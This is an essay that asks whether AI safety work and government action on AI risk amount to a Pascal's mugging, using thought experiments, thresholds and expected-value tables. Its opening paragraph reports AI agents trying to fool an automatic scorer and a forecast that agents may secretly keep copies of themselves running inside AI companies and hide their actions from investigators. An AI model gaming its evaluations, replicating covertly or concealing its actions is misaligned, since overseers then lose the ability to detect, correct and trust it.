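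Cotra fears that evidence will become scarce. The agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have concentrated on fooling human investigators instead. She thinks that within six months, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. If later agents hide their actions better, or companies conceal what they find, the Hugging Face attack may be the last clear warning. A year without reported incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the agents had become better at hiding it.

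Suppose the mugger let Pascal keep his wallet for a year and performed a small wonder every week, each three times as likely from a magician as from a swindler. After 34 weeks, Pascal would think the mugger was more likely a magician than a swindler. He could then reasonably pay, having risked nothing while he waited. A government that had to decide about AI tonight would be worse off than one that could wait, but it would already have the results of many tests and investigations, and the deadline wouldn't make its probability estimate as low as Pascal's initial one.

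Governments rarely have to choose between acting immediately and waiting for proof. Inspectors need training and treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that does nothing until the evidence is decisive may be unable to respond in time. It can start these preparations while its estimate of the risk is still modest, and decide whether to halt AI development after it has seen more evidence.

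## Whether paying changes the outcome

Paying to prevent a disaster can be absurd even when the disaster is very likely. Thornley shows this with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds a lot like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

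His reply shouldn't persuade anybody. To see why, replace one in a bajillion with Pascal's one in 10^16. Paying changes the result only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails:

10^-16 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-17

This is the difference-making probability, and the 50% baseline risk contributes only a factor of one half. If God loaded the coin so that hell was 90% likely, the probability would rise to 9 × 10^-17, and you should still keep your wallet. One reader thought it might make sense to hand over the wallet in a situation this crazy, but conceded that it would still be a Pascal's mugging if God and his coin were replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

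People who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that p(doom) is 10% also need to show that acting would lower that risk. Nobody can lower a risk by more than its full amount, which here is ten percentage points. A tiny baseline risk would therefore defeat the case for acting, but a large one can't establish it by itself.

The baseline risk still matters when an effort removes a fixed fraction of it. A programme that prevents one in a hundred catastrophes lowers a 10% risk by one in 1,000, but a 0.1% risk by only one in 100,000.

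Thornley doesn't conclude that AI safety work is a mugging. He thinks you are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the big decisions, so your chance of averting doom is far better than one in a bajillion. It surely is, but it could still be tiny. If each of four people in a chain has a 1% chance of passing your influence on, it reaches the president one time in 100 million, and the president still has to do something that works.

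### Individuals and governments

Several readers objected that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what the United States or the world should do, and assume that action on that scale could lower the risk. Thornley had mostly seen the argument used to reply to individuals who feared they were being pushed into a career by a Pascal's mugging. He agreed that for governments, this assumption about effectiveness is uncontroversial enough to leave unstated.

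He may have conceded a little too much, since a government can't fix God's coin either. The premise is plausible for AI because people at a fairly small number of companies build the systems, and a government can fund research on them, inspect them or forbid them. These efforts might still fail, because other countries could carry on building AI or the research could turn out to be useless. But even if the government has only a 1% chance of turning a catastrophe into a safe outcome, that is 100 trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger. To call the government's choice Pascalian, a critic has to argue that research, regulation and treaties are all almost certain to fail, not just that p(doom) is uncertain.

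### Paying the same mugger a million times

Individuals can reply that small efforts add up. A commenter on Thornley's story imagined a huge number of separate actions that together were certain to save everyone. If you rejected each one because its chance of mattering was tiny, everybody would go to hell, and refusing would have saved you very little.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen gives a similar example in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are ten million interceptors, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a hit. If people launch them all, the chance that every one misses is about one in 22,000. If each operator decides that one in a million is too small a chance to bother with, the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth.

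The chances add up because the interceptors can succeed or fail separately, whereas payments to a mugger all succeed or fail together. If Pascal pays the same man a million times, his chance of getting anything is still about one in 10^16, because every payment depends on whether the man has magical powers. The same is true of payments to Balfour's stranger in the pub, although his story involves no magic. If a million drinkers each gave him £2, they might guarantee that the vaccine laboratory kept running, but they would still have only a one in a billion chance of stopping the plague, because that is the chance that there is a plague to stop.

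Work on AI safety also rests on shared assumptions. If the danger isn't real, or if nobody can make a superintelligent system safe, none of the thousands of researchers will change the outcome. We should therefore ask how likely their combined efforts are to change it. The project isn't Pascalian just because each person has a tiny chance of making the difference, but if the whole project's chance is tiny, adding more people won't help.

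Yudkowsky made much the same point when he defended donations to MIRI. He said that when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each added unit of effort can raise the probability of success only slightly. In his view, the case for donating would be a Pascal's wager only if humanity's entire route to survival had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion. He added that he doesn't take on long-term projects with odds as low as one in 2,000 of saving the world.

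This test gives the right answer about the interceptors and Balfour's pub, but a donor can't use it to determine whether her own money makes a difference. If a theatre needs ten stagehands and has a hundred, the last one to join takes part in a successful production without contributing to it. A donor needs to know both that the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success and that it would go worse without her money.

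### One chance in a million

Lewis thinks an individual should ignore her chance only if it is below one in a million, because people routinely guard against risks that small. For example, jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can fly and land on the other engine, but pilots still train for a failure.

Lewis also considers voting. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 20 million voters and k equal to 4, the chance is one in five million. If the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of 30 million residents, the vote is worth $6,000 to the country but only a fiftieth of a cent to the voter. A rule against acting on chances below one in a million would imply that this vote is irrational, which he doubts.

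Voting is an imperfect comparison for safety research. As one critic of the analogy pointed out, democracy works only if most people take part, so voters help to maintain it even when they don't decide the result. The size of a majority can also affect what a government does. Safety research that doesn't change the outcome may have no similar benefits. We also know exactly how votes decide elections, but not how much research it would take to prevent a catastrophe.

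### Slicing a risk

A worse problem with thresholds is that people can divide any risk into smaller ones. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of injury. If you divide the crossing into ten steps, the risk of each step is below one in a million, so someone who ignored risks that small would never look. Over 60 years of daily crossings, that person's chance of injury would be about 16%.

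Choosing another threshold doesn't help. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, and Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, according to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses a later paper by Kosonen. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which could happen in a thousand equally likely ways. Her chance of preventing it in any particular way is one in 100,000. By Buffon's standard, she should ignore all thousand possibilities, and so ignore a 1% chance of saving everyone. By Condorcet's, she should ignore none of them, but if each is divided into two equally likely possibilities, her chance for each falls to one in 200,000 and she should ignore them all.

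Kosonen shows that grouping possibilities by how good their results are, which one might do to avoid arbitrary divisions, can lead people to choose a plainly worse option. She imagines two space programmes that cost the same, either of which might extend humanity's future from one billion years to two billion or five billion.

| Programme | Chance of two billion years | Chance of five billion years |
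|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2% |
| Second | 4% | 1% |

The two programmes give the same result in every situation except one, which has a probability of 1%. In that situation the first programme gives humanity five billion years and the second gives it two billion, so the first is better. But if people ignore every chance up to just above 2%, they ignore the five-billion-year outcome in both programmes. They then compare a 3% chance of two billion years under the first programme with a 4% chance under the second, and choose the second. Nobody would set the threshold as high as 2%, but the same thing can happen at any threshold.

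Lewis recognizes the slicing problem and suggests that a chance passes if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing things up. A pilot's briefing passes this looser test. If briefings prevent one in a thousand of the fatal crashes that engine failure would otherwise cause, each has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of saving its flight. But over ten million flights a year, they would prevent about one crash a century, so a pilot who gives them is following a policy that saves lives. The mugger fails the test however we group the payments, because a billion people paying him have hardly a better chance than one. The looser test therefore separates the two cases, although people could disagree a lot about which ways of dividing things up are "reasonable".

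### Ten thousand people and one percentage point

Now consider 10,000 people who work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each accounts for one chance in a million:

0.01 / 10,000 = 10^-6

With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 lives each. The table shows the result for different total reductions. The last column uses 10^16 future lives on Earth instead of the people alive now.

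| Total reduction in risk | One person's share | Expected present lives | Expected lives out of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10^11 |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10^10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 10^8 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 10^6 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10^16 | 0.0000008 | 1 |

Whether 80 lives is a lot depends on what else the person could do. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post, says that the best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Somebody who took an ordinary job and gave such charities $10,000 a year for 40 years would save 80 lives. On these figures, the present-lives version favours safety work if the total reduction is above one in 10,000, and the ordinary job if it is below.

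Slicing doesn't affect this comparison. In the third row, the whole group saves 800,000 lives, the same number it would save by donating. If we divide each career into 10,000 working days, each day saves 0.008 lives either way. A person who compares benefits with costs therefore needs no threshold and doesn't have to decide whether to think of herself as an individual or as part of a group.

If the chance is below one in 10,000, only future people can justify the career. A person may reasonably care about the next few centuries, so counting future people doesn't by itself make the career Pascalian. But further down the table, the case depends more on the size of the future and less on what the group is likely to achieve. In the last row, 10,000 people spend their working lives on one chance in a trillion. Each person's share of that chance equals the probability Pascal gives the mugger's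 promise, so their work is as Pascalian as his payment, even if p(doom) is 50%.

The fourth row is close to a real estimate. According to *Summary*, Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. A donation of $10,000 then has one chance in 10 billion of making the difference. That is worth 0.8 present lives, while she estimates that the same money would save 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation. She describes her figures for AI as conservative. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the donation is worth 80 lives, far more than the same donation to the malaria charity.

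She points out that even with the lower risk, humanity would have to last only another 265 years for the AI donation to be the better choice. This argument relies on far fewer future people than one that counts 10^58 emulated lives. But the reduction of a hundredth is an assumption, and the answer depends on it at least as much as on p(doom).

### What one more person adds

The calculation so far assumes that each of the 10,000 has an equal share of the result. A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to valuing a career this way. A thousand researchers are probably less than twice as likely to prevent a disaster as 500, so one more researcher adds less than the average.

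The average launch can save far more lives than the last one. If only one interceptor were available, launching it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. If people launch all ten million interceptors, the average is about 800 lives per launch. But the last launch matters only if all the others miss, so it adds about a third of a life in expectation.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures contributions in microdooms, or one-in-a-million reductions in existential risk. One of its models divides a reduction of ten percentage points among the roughly 350 people then in the field, which gives an average of 286 microdooms each. A second model assumes that 100,000 people would achieve a reduction of 20 percentage points, with logarithmically diminishing returns. In that model, one more career at the field's size then averts 49 microdooms. The formula implies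 that if the field had 10,000 people, the next one would avert fewer than two.

Two microdooms would still be worth about 16,000 present lives. The post concludes that every extra professional averts at least one microdoom, but all its models assume that the field can lower the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. A sceptic who thinks the whole field can lower it by only 0.01 points should divide the results by at least a thousand.

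The figure falls further if someone equally good would take the job you turn down, because your taking it then changes very little. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a student's 2026 attempt at the calculation, assumes that 30% of a new researcher's work would not otherwise be done, which would reduce 8,000 lives to 2,400. The student calls the 30% a judgement call, and later stopped endorsing the post's figures after a forecaster found that one of its sources had given a 25% risk of catastrophe, not 0.75%.

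The answers vary wildly because they rest on so many guesses. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a median of one life saved for every five minutes of a researcher's work and a low figure of one life for every year. The low figure is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to an effective charity. Neither figure is close to one chance in 10^16, but someone choosing a career would act very differently depending on which was right.

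### Muggers who cancel each other out

All these sums assume that paying helps. Hiller and Hasan question this in defense of Pascal. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that the next person in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but so is his own offer. He has drawn Pascal's attention to an unlikely reward for paying but not to the unlikely rewards for refusing. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the only remaining effect of paying is that Pascal loses his wallet.

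This lets Pascal keep maximising expected value without ignoring small probabilities. But the chances of a reward for paying and a reward for refusing have to match very closely. If the reward is 10^18 days and Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10^16, the reward for refusing must be at least 99% as likely as the reward for paying, or handing over the wallet is worth it. The mugger's promise is at least some evidence of a reward for paying, and Pascal has no such promise for refusing.

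Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers most likely wouldn't bother with Pascal's wallet, so the request is no evidence that the man has them. This is a fair reason to doubt him, but it hardly shows that the chances match to within 1%. Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that Yudkowsky considered and rejected this answer in 2007.

Their argument about which small chances don't cancel is stronger. If Pascal gives away his wallet, it might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might fly into his own. He has no reason to think either more likely, so those chances cancel. But when he drives a car, the emissions might make the world slightly better, but are more likely to make it worse. There is also a minute chance that the mugger will knock him out at any particular quadrillionth of a second. Stepping back lowers every one of those chances, and standing still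 has no comparable effect.

### Safety work that raises the risk

How AI safety work could prevent a catastrophe is better understood than how paying Pascal's mugger could, but safety work can also make things worse. One reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* believes that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. For example, a model that deceives its users less is safer in one respect, but it is also a better product. The reader also worries that work on today's models may crowd out more important long-term research. Another reader said that researchers can easily do harm by exaggerating their results, which encourages false hope.

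A reader made a similar point to Thornley. In the coin story, the stranger can only help or do nothing, but someone who works on AI might also cause the catastrophe. The reader thought most people in the field believe that some respected projects are raising the risk and disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include the chance of causing doom.

Adding it is simple if the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Let q be the probability that the work helps, and assume that otherwise it does equal harm. A share of one in a million is then worth

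(2q − 1) × 8,000 lives

If q is 90%, this is 6,400 lives, so a 10% chance of doing harm reduces the benefit by only a fifth. At 60% it is 1,600. At 50.5% it is 80, no better than the ordinary job with donations, and at 40% the researcher causes a net loss of 1,600 lives in expectation. If the harm could be larger than the benefit, q has to be higher to compensate.

Many projects will probably have no effect. One commenter cited a model by the research group Rethink Priorities whose default settings give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. Together, these imply about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. The default settings are not measurements, but they seem to describe a single project better than the assumption that everyone in the field contributes equally.

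Larger stakes don't strengthen the case for a project when nobody knows whether it would increase or reduce the risk of extinction. The mugger could always make up for a low probability by promising more, because Pascal assumed that paying would do no harm beyond the loss of his wallet. If a project is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, its expected effect on the risk is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by 10^58 lives. If the project is slightly more likely to cause extinction, counting future people makes it look far worse. The long-future version therefore depends even more than the present-lives version on judging correctly whether a project increases or reduces the risk.

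It is easier to tell whether some kinds of work raise or lower the risk than others. An independent investigation of an incident could mislead people or give developers ideas, but it is hard to see why it would do harm more often than good. A technique that makes models both safer and more useful is harder to judge, because it can also speed up development, and its overall effect depends on how much that raises the risk. A halt in one country may give people more time or hand the lead to less careful developers. Supporters and opponents of a halt can therefore both believe that they are lowering the risk, although at least one group must be wrong.

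A forum commenter imagined a civilisation that can save itself only if every adult stamps the correct foot at the same moment. A politician starts a movement for the left foot. If everyone stamps it, this is as likely to destroy the civilisation immediately as to save it. The civilisation's baseline risk is high and its people can change the outcome, but they have no reason to join the movement until they learn which foot is correct. Money spent on learning that could be worth far more to them than money spent on persuading people to stamp.
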